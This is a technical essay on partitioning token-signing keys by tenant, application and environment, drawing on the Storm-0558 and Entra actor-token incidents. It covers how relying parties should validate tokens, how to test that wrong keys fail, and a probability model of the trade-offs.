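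Microsoft gave its most recent explicit status in its November 2025 report: "Partitioning implemented for many key types. Scope limited for sensitive keys." That is progress, but a customer can't tell from it whether the boundaries follow tenants, clouds or something else, or whether two customers still share a key. Microsoft was more precise about related work, reporting that it had moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens to hardware that protects data while in use. Its standard libraries were also checking more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used inside the company, which bears directly on the fault that allowed access to business mailboxes with the consumer key.

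According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their targets, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. The summary does not name these objectives or mention key partitioning. The earlier progress page listed 29 objectives. If Microsoft has not since shortened that list, partitioning could be among these 18 or the other 11.

In July, Microsoft reported in *Securing our future* (2026) that "cross-boundary credential isolation" had reached 98.7%, up from about 98% in November. Microsoft had earlier described this as removing stored secrets that would let someone recreate tokens in another tenant. Removing them is useful because someone could use such a secret to cross a boundary without a signing key, but the 98.7% figure doesn't measure how many customers share a signing key.

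Microsoft reported all these figures itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board had found that the company left a mistaken explanation of the key theft uncorrected for six months, so outside checks would be useful. The Board recommended that CISA ask the major providers each year which of the listed practices they had adopted, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer. Such a review could show whether Microsoft's partitions separate customers.

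### Many issuers on one deployment, or a deployment for each tenant

An organisation that runs its own identity provider has to decide how much to separate besides the keys. It can run one installation that acts as 200 issuers, each with its own key, or 200 separate installations.

The identity software company Duende sells IdentityServer 8, a product for the first approach. *Token Issuer Isolation*, a post by Abuhakmeh on the company's website, describes a single deployment that creates a separate signing key, key set and replacement schedule for each issuer, so one tenant's keys can change monthly and another's quarterly.

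Abuhakmeh regards this as the "sweet spot" between a shared key and separate deployments, which he says give the most isolation but at "tremendous operational cost". Duende profits if readers agree. Some of his comparisons are also estimates without data, such as recovery in minutes to hours instead of hours to days. The basic argument does not depend on those numbers. Separate keys on one deployment limit the damage when a single key is stolen, and they cost much less to run than 200 installations that each need patches, backups and monitoring.

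How well separate keys work depends on how the thief gets in. If someone finds a stray backup of Birchwood's key, both designs expose only Birchwood. If someone takes control of the server that signs for all 200 issuers, the shared deployment may expose every tenant, because the thief can copy the keys or have the server sign any token. Abuhakmeh acknowledges this and lists infrastructure break-ins, insiders and attacks through software suppliers as threats that need other controls.

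Storing each tenant's keys in a separate vault, as he suggests, helps if an attacker breaks into one vault. It helps less if an attacker compromises the signing software, because a process that serves every issuer needs access to every vault.

The Galluzzo and Regenscheid draft has a similar distinction. It allows providers to use single-tenant keys for longer than shared ones, but in its example of a single-tenant arrangement, each tenant has its own key-management service as well as its own key. A deployment with 200 issuers and one key-management service falls between the draft's categories, so a provider would have to justify using its keys for the longer period.

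Separate deployments have weaknesses too. An operator with 200 of them may miss a patch on one, and if a single automated system installs every deployment, whoever controls that system can reach every tenant. Sometimes a shared, well-guarded signing system is safer than several unevenly guarded ones. The Board reported that after the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft issued new consumer and enterprise keys from its enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer than the older consumer system.

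Abuhakmeh overstates one benefit. He writes that replaying one tenant's token against another is "mathematically impossible", and that separation by key does not depend on policy. The mathematics guarantees only that Birchwood's private key can't produce a signature that passes under Alder's public key. Configuration determines which public keys the application loads for Alder, and Microsoft's mail system was misconfigured.

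His sample evidence for auditors has a related gap. It includes a monthly automated test that one tenant's applications reject tokens issued for another tenant. Alder's applications could pass this test while still accepting Birchwood's key, because a genuine Birchwood token names Birchwood as its issuer and they can reject it for that alone. A thief with Birchwood's key would sign a token that names Alder as the issuer. To test for this, an operator has to forge such a token with a test tenant's key.

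An organisation can use different designs for different tenants. The example service could run its 188 commercial tenants as separate issuers on one deployment, give the government cloud a second deployment with its own staff and hardware, and put staging on a third. It would then maintain three installations instead of 200, and an attacker who took over the staging server would find no customer's key on it.

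## Separate keys for each application or audience

A thief with a tenant's key can still forge tokens for every application the tenant uses, which for Birchwood means all ten. If the identity provider signs Birchwood's payroll tokens with one key and its email tokens with another, a thief with the payroll key can get only the payslips, provided the other nine applications reject tokens signed with that key.

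Checking the audience field can't replace separate keys, because whoever holds a signing key can write any audience into a token. Applications should still check the field. Microsoft tells web service developers to accept only tokens that name their own service, and this check matters wherever two services accept the same key.

Keys are easier to separate by application than by tenant in one respect. An administrator can set the address of the payroll application's key set once, whereas with tenant keys, a shared payroll application has to find out which tenant a token belongs to before it can choose a key. The issuer name can stay the same, and nobody has to relink Ana's accounts. But an issuer normally publishes one key set, which every application that trusts the issuer loads, so the provider has to publish the payroll key at a separate address or deliver it to the payroll application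 directly.

Payroll must also stop accepting the shared key. Administrators can easily miss this step, because logins work whether or not they do it.

| Keys that payroll accepts | What a thief with the payroll key can open | What a thief with the shared key can open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key only | No such key exists | All 10 applications |
| Both keys | Payroll | All 10 applications |
| Payroll key only | Payroll | The other 9 applications |

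In the middle row, the provider must guard an extra key, and payroll is slightly worse off than before because stealing either key now exposes it.

### A key pair for one application

By default, an application registered in Microsoft Entra ID gets tokens signed with Microsoft's global keys. An administrator can give it a key of its own, using the procedure in Microsoft's *Customize claims issued in the JSON web token (JWT) for enterprise applications*:

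1. The administrator creates a private key and a certificate that contains the matching public key.
2. She uploads both to the application's service principal, which is the record of that application in one tenant. She marks the private key for signing and the public key for verifying, and includes the password that unlocks the private key.
3. Entra signs the application's tokens with the new private key.
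4. The application's developer adds its identifier, "appid", to the web address from which the application loads Entra's metadata. The metadata then points to a key set for that application, and the application checks signatures against it.

Because a service principal belongs to one tenant, the new key covers one application for one customer. Other applications read the default key set, so they reject tokens signed with the new key without needing any changes.

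Microsoft built this feature to let administrators customise a token's fields, such as the value that identifies the user, rather than to contain theft. An attacker who could alter those fields might impersonate someone else, so Microsoft wants the application to acknowledge that its tokens may have been customised. Using a separate key is one way to do that. An application that serves a single tenant can instead change a setting called "acceptMappedClaims" and keep using the global key, so customised fields don't prove that an application has its own key.

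The procedure also creates new opportunities for theft. Entra accepts the private key only as an uploaded file, so the key must first exist outside Entra. Microsoft's sample script generates it on the administrator's computer and saves a password-protected copy in a temporary folder. It then prints the uploaded data, including the protected key and its password, on the screen. A theft would expose only one application, but it could be more likely than before, because Microsoft guards the key that this one replaces. Administrators should at least remove the printed password and delete the local copies.

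An attacker who takes over an account with permission to change the service principal could upload his own signing key instead of stealing the existing one. An application that already reads its own key set would probably accept tokens signed with the attacker's key. Entra has a lock that blocks such changes. Administrators may have to switch it off to add the application's key and should switch it back on afterwards.

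When an administrator adds an application from Microsoft's catalogue to Entra and chooses SAML, Entra generates a signing certificate for that application alone, according to Microsoft's *Manage certificates for federated single sign-on*. The administrator uploads the certificate to the application, which uses it to check assertions. These applications do not load a shared key set, so the others reject assertions signed with that key unless somebody gives them the same certificate.

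These certificates last three years by default, including on Azure in China. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend at most one year for any token-signing key. Microsoft warns that an application that doesn't check expiry dates will keep accepting an expired certificate. Someone who steals one of these keys can reach only one application, but may be able to do so for years.

In May 2022, the identity services company Okta changed from one SAML certificate for a customer's whole organisation to one for each application, according to its *Security risk for org wide certificate*. Customers can still choose the organisation-wide certificate, which Okta describes as simpler to manage but riskier, because a compromise would affect every application that relies on it.

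Office 365, Microsoft's suite of email and office software, was a late exception. Okta signed its customers' Office 365 logins with organisation-level certificates until 2026. It began offering application-level certificates that July for preview systems and from the August release for production. According to Okta's *Update Office 365 App instance to support on demand rotation*, the change removes a single point of failure and lets customers replace a certificate on demand. Customers have to make the change themselves, and if a company hasn't, a thief with its organisation-wide key could probably still open its email, which is often the application that most needs a separate key.

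### A symmetric key for each pair of servers

An organisation can also separate audiences with symmetric keys. An authorisation server, which issues access tokens, and a resource server, the relying party that receives them, share one secret key:

1. The organisation generates a random key for that one pair of servers and gives a copy to each over a protected channel.
2. The authorisation server uses the key to compute a code from the token's text, usually with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short value that nobody can compute without the key. It attaches the code where a signature would go.
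3. The resource server finds the key that it shares with that authorisation server, computes the code again and compares the two.

Suppose an organisation has 3 authorisation servers and 40 resource servers, and every resource server accepts tokens from all three. It then needs 3 × 40 = 120 keys. Each authorisation server holds 40 of them, and each resource server holds 3.

| Where the thief gets in | Keys stolen | Tokens the thief can forge |
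|---|---|---|
| One resource server | 3 | Tokens to that server, in the name of any of the 3 issuers |
| One authorisation server | 40 | Tokens to all 40 resource servers, in that issuer's name |
| A backup that holds the key of one pair | 1 | Tokens to one resource server, in one issuer's name |

The outcome in the middle row is no better than if the authorisation server had used a single key for everything. Pair keys limit the damage from break-ins at resource servers, which are more numerous and often less well guarded. If all 40 resource servers shared one symmetric key, an attacker who broke into the weakest could forge tokens for the rest.

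With symmetric keys, each resource server can also forge tokens to itself. Someone who controls the payroll server can already read the payslips, but a thief who sees only its settings, for instance in an old backup, could use the symmetric key to log in to payroll as anyone. A public key would be useless to him. Symmetric keys also weaken the logs as evidence. After a disputed salary change, an investigator can't use the token to show that the authorisation server issued it, because the payroll server could have made the same token.

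Pair keys also scale badly, which is one reason Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against symmetric signing, although they accept that a unique key for each pair limits the damage from a leak. If the organisation replaces each key every three months, it must coordinate 480 replacements a year, each between two servers.

Asymmetric key pairs would give the same separation with the same number of keys, 120 private and 120 public. Only the three authorisation servers would hold private keys, so a thief could not sign tokens with keys leaked from a resource server. Symmetric pair keys therefore make sense mainly for software that cannot check public-key signatures.

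### Keys derived from a master secret

An operator can avoid storing many separate keys by deriving them from one master secret. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this for requests to its cloud. Each user or role has a secret access key, but AWS tells customers not to sign requests with it directly. Instead, the customer's software uses it to derive a signing key that works for one service, in one region, on one day.

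In the method AWS documents, called Signature Version 4, S is the secret access key and HMAC(key, text) is the function described above, using the hash SHA-256:

```
K_date    = HMAC("AWS4" + S, date)
K_region  = HMAC(K_date, region)
K_service = HMAC(K_region, service)
K_sign    = HMAC(K_service, "aws4_request")

signature = HMAC(K_sign, text to sign)
```

The text to sign contains the time, the date, the region, the service and a hash of the request. AWS repeats the calculation and compares its result with the signature it received.

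Each line feeds the result of the line above into HMAC as the key. Nobody can feasibly run HMAC backwards, so a thief who steals one of the values can compute those below it but not those above. Suppose he steals a value that the backup job derived on 7 October to use the storage service in the region us-east-1:

| Stolen value | Requests the thief can sign as the backup job |
|---|---|
| K_sign or K_service | To storage in us-east-1, on 7 October |
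| K_region | To every service in us-east-1, on 7 October |
| K_date | To every service in every region, on 7 October |
| S | To every service in every region, on any day until the customer withdraws S |

In every row, the thief can do only what the backup job has permission to do. The service matters too, because a thief with a derived key for the AWS service that issues temporary credentials might use it to get credentials that still work after the day ends.

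AWS's key derivation restricts a stolen K_sign more firmly than an audience field restricts a stolen token-signing key. If a thief changes "storage" to "database" in a request, AWS will derive the key for the database service, and the thief's signature won't match.

AWS also has a variant, Signature Version 4A, for requests that are valid in several regions. It derives a key pair from S and the access key's identifier. The date, region and service appear only in the text that the customer's software signs, so a thief who steals the derived private key can write any values for them, much as a thief with an ordinary token-signing key can write any audience. Deriving keys restricts their use only if the restrictions are inputs to the derivation.

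Amazon's method signs requests, not tokens. The signature covers one particular request, including its address and usually its contents, so someone who intercepts it can't use it to make a different request. Even so, a token issuer could borrow the derivation. An authorisation server with a master secret M could compute the key that it shares with resource server r as follows:

```
K(r, month) = HMAC(HMAC(M, month), r)
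```

In the example with 3 authorisation servers and 40 resource servers, the authorisation servers would store 3 master secrets instead of 120 keys. Each resource server would still get three derived keys every month and could still forge tokens to itself. A thief who copied the payroll server's keys in October could forge payroll tokens until that server stopped accepting October's keys. A thief who stole one authorisation server's M could forge its tokens to all 40 resource servers, as he could with its 40 separate keys, but he could also derive next month's keys.

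### When a key per application does not pay

For small applications, the work of maintaining separate keys can outweigh the benefit. A company with 300 custom SAML applications, each with its own three-year certificate, has to replace about 100 certificates a year, or two a week. Okta's *How to rotate signing certificate for custom SAML applications* explains that the company does not automate this step because the application would stop working until it trusted the new certificate. Okta warns administrators 60 days before a certificate expires. For applications that can hold only one certificate at a time, Microsoft advises administrators to schedule downtime.

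With a single certificate, every login fails at once if somebody forgets to replace it. Grouping applications is a sensible compromise. If Birchwood's payroll, email and contracts applications each have their own key and the other seven share one, Birchwood needs 4 keys instead of 10. The same arrangement for all 200 tenants takes 800 keys instead of 2,000. Someone who steals the shared key could access all seven applications, so none of them should hold anything Birchwood wants to protect separately.

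Separate keys can also break token validation, because many applications fetch keys through a library that reads only the issuer's default key set. In Microsoft's recommended refresh procedure, the software builds the metadata address from the issuer's name and a fixed ending, with no place for an application's identifier. A library that followed this procedure exactly would never find the application's own key and would reject every token signed with it.

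That failure is safe in itself, but someone under pressure to restore logins might respond by adding the application's key to the default key set, where other applications would accept it, or by turning off signature checks. Before assigning a separate key, an administrator should confirm that the application can load its keys from a different address. If another company runs the application, only that company may be able to change the address.

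Single sign-on can make separate keys irrelevant. After a user logs in once, the identity provider keeps a session for them and issues a token for each application they open. Anyone who steals that session can get genuine tokens for all of the user's applications, each signed with the right key.

Giving each application its own signing key may not limit the damage if the key that signs identity tokens is stolen. In some systems, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe, the user first receives an identity token and exchanges it for access tokens to particular services. Someone with the identity-token key can forge an identity token for any user, including an administrator, and exchange it for an access token to any application that user may use.

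The exchange service can also undo the separation between application keys. If it accepts any token from the identity provider, a thief with the payroll key can forge a payroll token and trade it for an email token without the email key. The Storm-0558 intruders did something similar when they used a forged token to obtain others from an interface in Microsoft's mail system. To prevent this, the exchange service should accept only identity tokens signed with the key reserved for them. Separate keys then limit what a thief can do with one stolen application key, but the operator should protect the identity-token key first.

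## Making relying parties reject the wrong key

Partitioning signing keys works only if relying parties reject tokens signed with keys from outside their partition. This requires several checks on each token. If a developer leaves one out, genuine logins still work, so nobody may notice until someone presents a forged token.

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (RFC 8725; Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) sets the central rule. When a token has an issuer field, the application must confirm that the signing key belongs to that issuer and reject the token if it doesn't. *JWT BCP* (Sheffer, 2026), an August 2026 draft meant to replace RFC 8725, keeps the rule and adds advice on attacks discovered since 2020. Both leave each application to work out which keys an issuer owns, and Microsoft's mail system failed at this step in the Storm-0558 intrusion.

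### The checks in order

Suppose someone presents a token to Birchwood's own copy of the payroll application. The application should go through these steps and reject the token at the first failure:

1. Take the expected issuer from its own settings and compare it with the token's "iss" field. An application that instead trusts whatever issuer the token names, and fetches keys from there, will accept tokens from an issuer that the attacker runs himself. Every partition then fails, and he doesn't even need to steal a key.
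2. Load public keys only from that issuer's key set, using an address that also comes from the settings. If the address leads to a list that several issuers share, the boundary between those issuers fails unless step 5 restores it.
3. Find the key with the token's key identifier in that set. If there is no match, the application can refresh the set once and must then reject the token. Identifiers need not be unique across issuers. If an application keeps every issuer's keys in one store and looks them up by identifier alone, it may check a token in Alder's name with Birchwood's key, and the boundary between tenants fails.
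4. Verify the signature, using only the algorithm that the application allows for that key. Without this step anyone can write a token, so every partition fails.
5. Check that the key may sign for this issuer and tenant, and for this kind of token. When each issuer has its own key set, step 2 has already tied the key to the issuer. In a combined set, skipping this step removes the boundary between all the issuers in it. A separate key for software logins also loses its purpose if payroll accepts it for people.
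6. Check the audience, the tenant and the expiry time. Without the audience check, a dishonest payroll operator can use Ana's token at any other application that accepts the same key. Without the tenant check, one customer's genuine token may open another customer's data. Skipping the expiry check breaks no boundary between partitions, but a token copied last year will still work.

The algorithm in step 4 needs care because the token's header specifies it, and a forger writes the header. Some libraries accepted the value "none" and skipped the signature check. Others blocked "none" but let "noNE" through. In another attack, the forger changes "RS256", which uses a key pair, to "HS256", which uses a shared secret. Some libraries then used the issuer's public key, which anyone can download, as the secret. Sheffer therefore wants libraries to accept only algorithms that the developer has listed,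 and to check that the header's algorithm matches the one recorded for the key.

An application has to read the key identifier, and often the issuer, before it has verified anything. It can safely use these values to choose among entries it already holds. It should follow a key set address in the header only if that address is on an allowlist, and it should sanitize the key identifier before using it in a database query.

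A similar error can occur after the signature check. Some libraries support two layouts for signed tokens, and an application that verifies a token in one layout but extracts its fields as if it were in the other can read fields that nobody signed. The application should use only the fields that the library returns after verification.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid require relying parties to confirm a token's validity, scope, source and integrity before granting access, and want this done at the lowest level of use, such as the individual application or data set. This matters when a gateway at the edge of a network checks tokens for ten applications behind it. If the gateway accepts both the staging key and the production key, and passes on only the user's name, the production payroll application can't check which key signed the token. The gateway has to check each token against the keys that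 the destination application accepts, or each application has to check the token again.

Their rule requires every token to name its audience and every relying party to reject a token whose audience is missing or wrong. The original token standard makes the audience field optional, and Sheffer requires it where one issuer serves, or may later serve, more than one relying party.

### One application for many tenants

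Step 1 is simple when an application serves one customer. The shared payroll application from the earlier examples serves 200, so its settings cannot contain one expected issuer. It needs a list of customers instead:

| Issuer | Key set address | Data it may open |
|---|---|---|
| https://login.example.com/birchwood | https://login.example.com/birchwood/keys | Birchwood |
| https://login.example.com/alder | https://login.example.com/alder/keys | Alder |
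| 198 further rows | | |

The application reads the issuer from the token, finds the row with exactly that name, and rejects the token if there isn't one. It then loads the keys from that row's address and verifies the signature. Once the token has passed, the application takes the customer from the row's last column and ignores any tenant name elsewhere in the token or the request. A thief with Birchwood's key can therefore get only Birchwood's payslips, even if he names another customer.

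Matching the issuer exactly against a list of accepted issuers is safer than matching a pattern, such as every address that starts with "https://login.example.com/". Developers may prefer a pattern because the list takes work to keep up to date. But that pattern accepts all the identity provider's tenants, including a trial account that an attacker has just opened. The attacker's token would be genuine, so only a later check against the list of paying customers would stop him. Exact matching also avoids mistakes in writing the pattern.

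### Combined key sets

Some providers publish the keys of several issuers in one list. The key identifier can't separate those issuers, because a forger chooses it.

The provider can solve this by labelling each key with its issuer. In this invented example, one key signs for personal accounts and the other for all business tenants:

```
{
  "keys": [
    { "kid": "personal-10", "alg": "RS256", "n": "wB5kLx...",
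      "issuer": "https://login.example.com/personal" },
    { "kid": "business-10", "alg": "RS256", "n": "pZ9cRt...",
      "issuer": "https://login.example.com/{tenant}" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose the tokens also have a separate tenant field. The application should then run these checks:

```
key = entry whose kid matches the token's; reject if none
verify the signature with key, using only key.alg

expected = key.issuer, with {tenant} replaced by token.tenant
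reject if token.iss is not exactly expected
reject if the tenant named in token.iss is not token.tenant
reject if token.tenant is not a customer
open only the data of token.tenant
```

The fifth line may look unnecessary, because the two lines above it already compare the issuer. For the business key it is. The personal key's label has no placeholder, so those two lines never look at the tenant field, and a thief could use this gap:

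| Stolen key | Issuer he writes | Tenant he writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | birchwood | birchwood | Rejected, because the key's issuer is "personal" |
| Personal | personal | birchwood | Rejected only by the comparison of the two tenants |
| Personal | personal | personal | Opens personal accounts, if the application admits them |
| Business | alder | alder | Opens Alder's data |

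In the last row, the label with a placeholder separates personal accounts from business accounts, but a thief with the business key can still forge acceptable tokens for any business tenant. To separate the 200 tenants in a combined list, the provider would have to give each its own key, labelled with its full issuer name. The list would then have 200 entries, or up to 400 while old and new keys overlap.

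Entra's combined key list for version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol follows the same pattern. Each key has an "issuer" field, which Microsoft added to the standard format. For consumer keys, the field contains the full name of the personal-account issuer. For organisational keys, it contains a template with a placeholder for the tenant, which Entra's tokens identify in a "tid" field. An application can therefore make the check that Microsoft's mail system lacked. It can't use the issuer field to separate one organisation's keys from another's, because organisations share the template.

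A label protects only applications that check it. Software normally ignores key-set fields it doesn't recognise, so an old library will still verify a forged token. Developers can open Entra's key set in a browser to confirm that the field appears at the address their application uses, then test whether their library checks it.

Where there is a choice, I think separate key sets are safer than a labelled list because a developer's mistake is easier to notice. If he forgets to add Alder's key set, Alder's employees can't log in and will complain. Forgetting to compare the label in a combined list may go unnoticed, because legitimate users can still log in, but so can a thief. An application that must use a combined list should choose the narrowest one available. For example, a business application has no reason to load a list that contains consumer keys.

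### A genuine token for the wrong tenant

A relying party can check a token with the right key and still give access to the wrong customer's data. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-Jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant let him act as any user in another Entra tenant, including its Global Administrators, who control everything in it.

Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, traced this to Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra directories. Microsoft's services use undocumented credentials called actor tokens to call one another on behalf of users. Azure AD Graph accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so it returned data from a tenant unrelated to the token.

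An attacker could have read user details, group memberships, security policies and device recovery keys. By acting as an administrator, they could also have created accounts and reached the tenant's email and files. Mollema tested the individual steps only in tenants he was allowed to use, so his claim that almost every tenant was exposed is an inference. Microsoft's response supports that inference. The company changed the interface worldwide within three days of his report and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 in *CVE-2025-55241*, its entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

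Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's security response centre, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had corrected the validation code and found no evidence of abuse. Customers can't easily confirm that there was no abuse because, according to Mollema, neither issuing an actor token nor reading data through the old interface left a log entry. Changes to a tenant usually did leave a record.

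Separate keys for each tenant would not by themselves have prevented this. If Entra had signed Mollema's token with a key that belonged only to his test tenant, the interface could still have looked up that tenant's key, found the signature valid, and opened another tenant's data. The missing step was to compare the tenant in the verified token with the tenant whose data he requested, and to refuse the request if they differed.

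Separate keys for each environment would probably have limited the damage. Microsoft runs its national clouds apart from the public one and gives them their own token-signing keys. Mollema therefore thinks an attacker in the public cloud could not have reached them, although he had no account there to test it. He also suspects that customers within the same national cloud were exposed to one another. If he's right, the difference is that a system in a national cloud trusts that cloud's keys whatever the token says, whereas per-tenant keys would have helped only if the interface had chosen the key by the tenant it was about to open.

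On 6 August 2025 Microsoft also stopped customers from using credentials they had added to Microsoft's applications to obtain actor tokens for this interface. That removed the route Mollema had used, and the tenant check protects against tokens obtained by a route found later.

### Standard validation libraries

A company with hundreds of applications can't rely on every developer to get these checks right. It can instead require all its applications to use one library that runs the checks by default.

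In April 2025 Microsoft reported that one hardened software development kit was validating 90% of the Entra identity tokens for Microsoft's own applications. In November 2025 it reported more than 94% for standard libraries, and its July 2026 progress summary gives no newer figure. Gallagher has said the aim is to use standard kits in all the company's applications.

These are percentages of tokens, so they may be a poor guide to the number of applications. If a few busy services account for most logins, hundreds of small or old applications could share the remaining 6%, and an attacker can choose among them. The actor-token flaw was in a legacy interface, and Mollema found it three months after Microsoft reported the 90% figure. Neither he nor Gallagher says whether that interface used the standard kit.

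I expect a library to be good at steps 1 to 4 and at tying keys to issuers if it can interpret the provider's labels. It is less able to check the tenant, because only the application has the information about whose payslips it is about to fetch. The application could pass that tenant to the library with every request, and the library could refuse to run without it. Developers can also switch checks off, so a company should search its code for those settings as well as for old versions.

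With a single library, the company has one piece of code to review and repair. The main objection is that a bug in it affects every application at once, but with 40 different implementations, the company might not know which of them had the bug.

### Testing that the wrong keys fail

The forged-token test used for the inventory can also show whether relying parties make these checks. Suppose the operator has 40 relying parties and five keys, and each relying party should trust exactly one key. Testing every key against every relying party takes 40 × 5 = 200 trials. The relying parties should accept 40 tokens and refuse the other 160.

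Each of the 160 wrong pairings needs three tokens, all with the right audience, a current expiry time and a working test account, so that none of these can cause the refusal:

| Issuer in the token | Key identifier in the token | Fault that an acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The relying party's own issuer | That of the wrong key | The application doesn't tie keys to issuers |
| The relying party's own issuer | That of the right key | The library ignores the signature, or tries other keys when the named one fails |
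| The wrong key's issuer | That of the wrong key | The application still trusts an issuer that it shouldn't |

For shared applications, the tester should also try a token whose issuer belongs to one tenant and whose tenant field names another. The tester should then use a genuine token from one test tenant to request data from a second, because tests with forged signatures would not have revealed the actor-token flaw.

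Tokens signed with a sixth, new and unpublished key make the results easier to interpret, because any relying party that accepts one isn't checking signatures at all. With one such token for each relying party, the basic plan has 40 + 480 + 40 = 560 tokens, which a script could send in under ten minutes at one a second.

In the following invented result, each group contains eight relying parties, and the cells show how many of them accepted a token signed with each key:

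| Relying parties | Commercial key | Government key | Staging key | Development key | Partner key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staging | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Partner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The relying parties accepted 45 pairings instead of 40. One of the five unwanted acceptances comes from a commercial application that trusts the staging key. The other four come from one partner application. If that application refused the unpublished key, it probably reads a combined key set without checking the labels.

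The 40 correct pairings should be tested too, because a relying party that is offline or doesn't recognise the test account rejects every token and so appears secure. The tester should send the correct token immediately before and after the forged ones, and discard the refusals if the correct token is rejected either time.

To make a test token, the tester needs the government key to sign in the commercial issuer's name, which the signing system should normally refuse to do. Adding a general override for testing is risky because attackers could use it to forge tokens. A separate signing function is safer if it accepts only test accounts with no real permissions, makes each token expire within five minutes and records every use. The keys then stay inside their protected hardware.

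The operator should repeat the test whenever something changes which keys a relying party loads or how it checks them. That includes a new library version, a new key set address, a new tenant or trusted issuer, a move to a different gateway, and a key replacement. A nightly run also catches changes that nobody reported. Microsoft says its own programme showed that security foundations last only when a company validates them continuously instead of relying on periodic audits.

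Replacing a key requires one extra trial. After the provider withdraws the old key and the relying parties have had time to refresh their copies, the tester should confirm that all 40 reject it. This trial has to take place before the provider destroys the private key.

### How failures show in the logs

For each token, a relying party should record the issuer, audience, tenant and key identifier, the issuer to which the key actually belongs, and the reason for any refusal. With those fields, an analyst can look for these patterns:

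| Log entry | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted, but the key belongs to a different issuer | A forgery, or a test that has found a faulty relying party |
| Accepted, but the token's tenant differs from the tenant of the data | A missing tenant check |
| Accepted, but the identity provider has no record of issuing the token | A forgery, or a gap in the provider's records |
| Refused because of a retired key | An outdated configuration, or someone trying an old stolen key |
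| Refused because of an unknown key | A relying party with an old copy of the key set, or a forgery attempt |
| Refused because of a wrong or missing audience | A misconfigured client, or someone reusing a token elsewhere |

The first two patterns should never occur outside a test, so a single entry justifies an immediate investigation. Refusals are harder to interpret. Hundreds of unknown-key refusals just after a key replacement probably come from old copies of the key set, but three refusals at one application on an ordinary night deserve a closer look. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an immediate alert for every wrong or missing audience. They also suggest watching for the identifiers of retired keys, which can be a sign of a mistake or an attack.

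Log entries that contradict themselves are another clue. When Mollema used an actor token to change a tenant, the audit log combined the impersonated administrator's account name with the display name of Microsoft's Exchange service. Anyone who checked only the account name would have seen what looked like an ordinary change by an administrator.

The comparison with the provider's records requires a unique identifier in every token, which both sides must log. It also requires combining the two sets of logs, which often means sharing them between companies. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require every component that handles tokens to keep tamper-resistant logs, and cloud providers to make their token records available to federal customers. Other customers would have to negotiate this access themselves.

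## What partitioning reduces and what it leaves

Partitioning limits what an attacker can access with one stolen key, but it also creates more keys to steal. A small probability model shows how far these two effects cancel out.

Suppose that, in the service with 200 tenants, each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, and relying parties reject any key used outside its partition. These figures are illustrative.

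### The odds with one key and with 200

```
n = number of tenants                             = 200
p = yearly chance that a thief gets a given key   = 0.01

One shared key
  P(thief can reach all n tenants)   = p                = 1%
  Expected number of tenants exposed = n × p            = 2

A separate key for each tenant
  P(thief can reach at least one)    = 1 − (1 − p)^n    = 86.6%
  P(thief can reach all n tenants)   = p^n              = 10^−400
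  Expected number of tenants exposed = n × p            = 2
```

With separate keys, each key has a 99% chance of surviving the year. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 200 times gives 13.4%, the chance that every key survives, so the chance of at least one theft is about 87%. The expected number of exposed tenants is the same in both designs, but the years look very different:

| Tenants exposed in a year | One shared key | 200 separate keys |
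|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 13.4% |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 85.0% |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 11 to 199 | 0 | Less than 0.001% |
| All 200 | 1% | Practically 0 |

With separate keys, the provider suffers two thefts a year on average instead of one a century with the shared key, but each theft exposes one tenant instead of all 200. Birchwood's own risk is 1% a year in both designs.

If the harm is proportional to the number of exposed tenants, separate keys don't reduce the expected harm in this model, and they may cost more. Suppose each theft costs the provider $50,000 to investigate and each exposed tenant costs another $10,000. The shared key then costs an average of $20,500 a year (0.01 × $50,000 + 2 × $10,000), and the separate keys cost $120,000 (2 × $50,000 + 2 × $10,000).

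Separate keys are cheaper if exposing every customer at once would add more than about $10 million to the loss, for instance by ending the business. An extra loss of $10 million adds 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a year to the cost of the shared key, which makes the two designs roughly equal.

### Gains beyond avoiding one disaster

Separate keys also let a provider guard one partition better than the rest. If it cuts the yearly chance of compromise for a ministry's key from 1% to 0.1%, the ministry's risk falls tenfold, even if a bakery's key stays at 1%. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires hardware security modules for high-impact federal systems but lets low-impact systems keep keys in software.

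The provider could instead protect a single shared key to the higher standard, giving all 200 tenants the 0.1% risk. The shared key would then expose 0.2 tenants a year on average, and separate keys would match that only if each of the 200 met the same standard. The argument for separate keys is stronger when the best protection is too expensive or too slow to use for every login.

Partitioning can also reduce the number of servers that hold each key. Suppose 20 servers sign tokens for 200 tenants. If the tenants share one key, every server needs it, and an intruder who takes over any server can copy it. If each tenant has its own key and the provider assigns two servers to each group of 20 tenants, each key is on two servers, and an intruder who takes over one server gets 20 of the 200 keys.

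Creating 200 keys doesn't by itself limit which keys each server holds. The production checklist in Duende Software's *IdentityServer Deployment* calls for all instances of the software to share signing keys, so a customer who runs all 200 issuers on one installation with 20 servers would have every key on every server.

Partitioning also reduces what an attacker gains from each stolen key. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible may decide that one tenant isn't worth the effort and look elsewhere. Partitioning won't deter a spy who wants only the ministry's email, because he can ignore the other 199 keys.

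### Why the chance for each key may change

The model kept the chance of theft at 1% for each key, but it probably changes when one key becomes 200:

| Yearly chance for each separate key | Chance of at least one theft | Expected number of tenants exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 1% | 87% | 2 |
| 2% | 98% | 4 |

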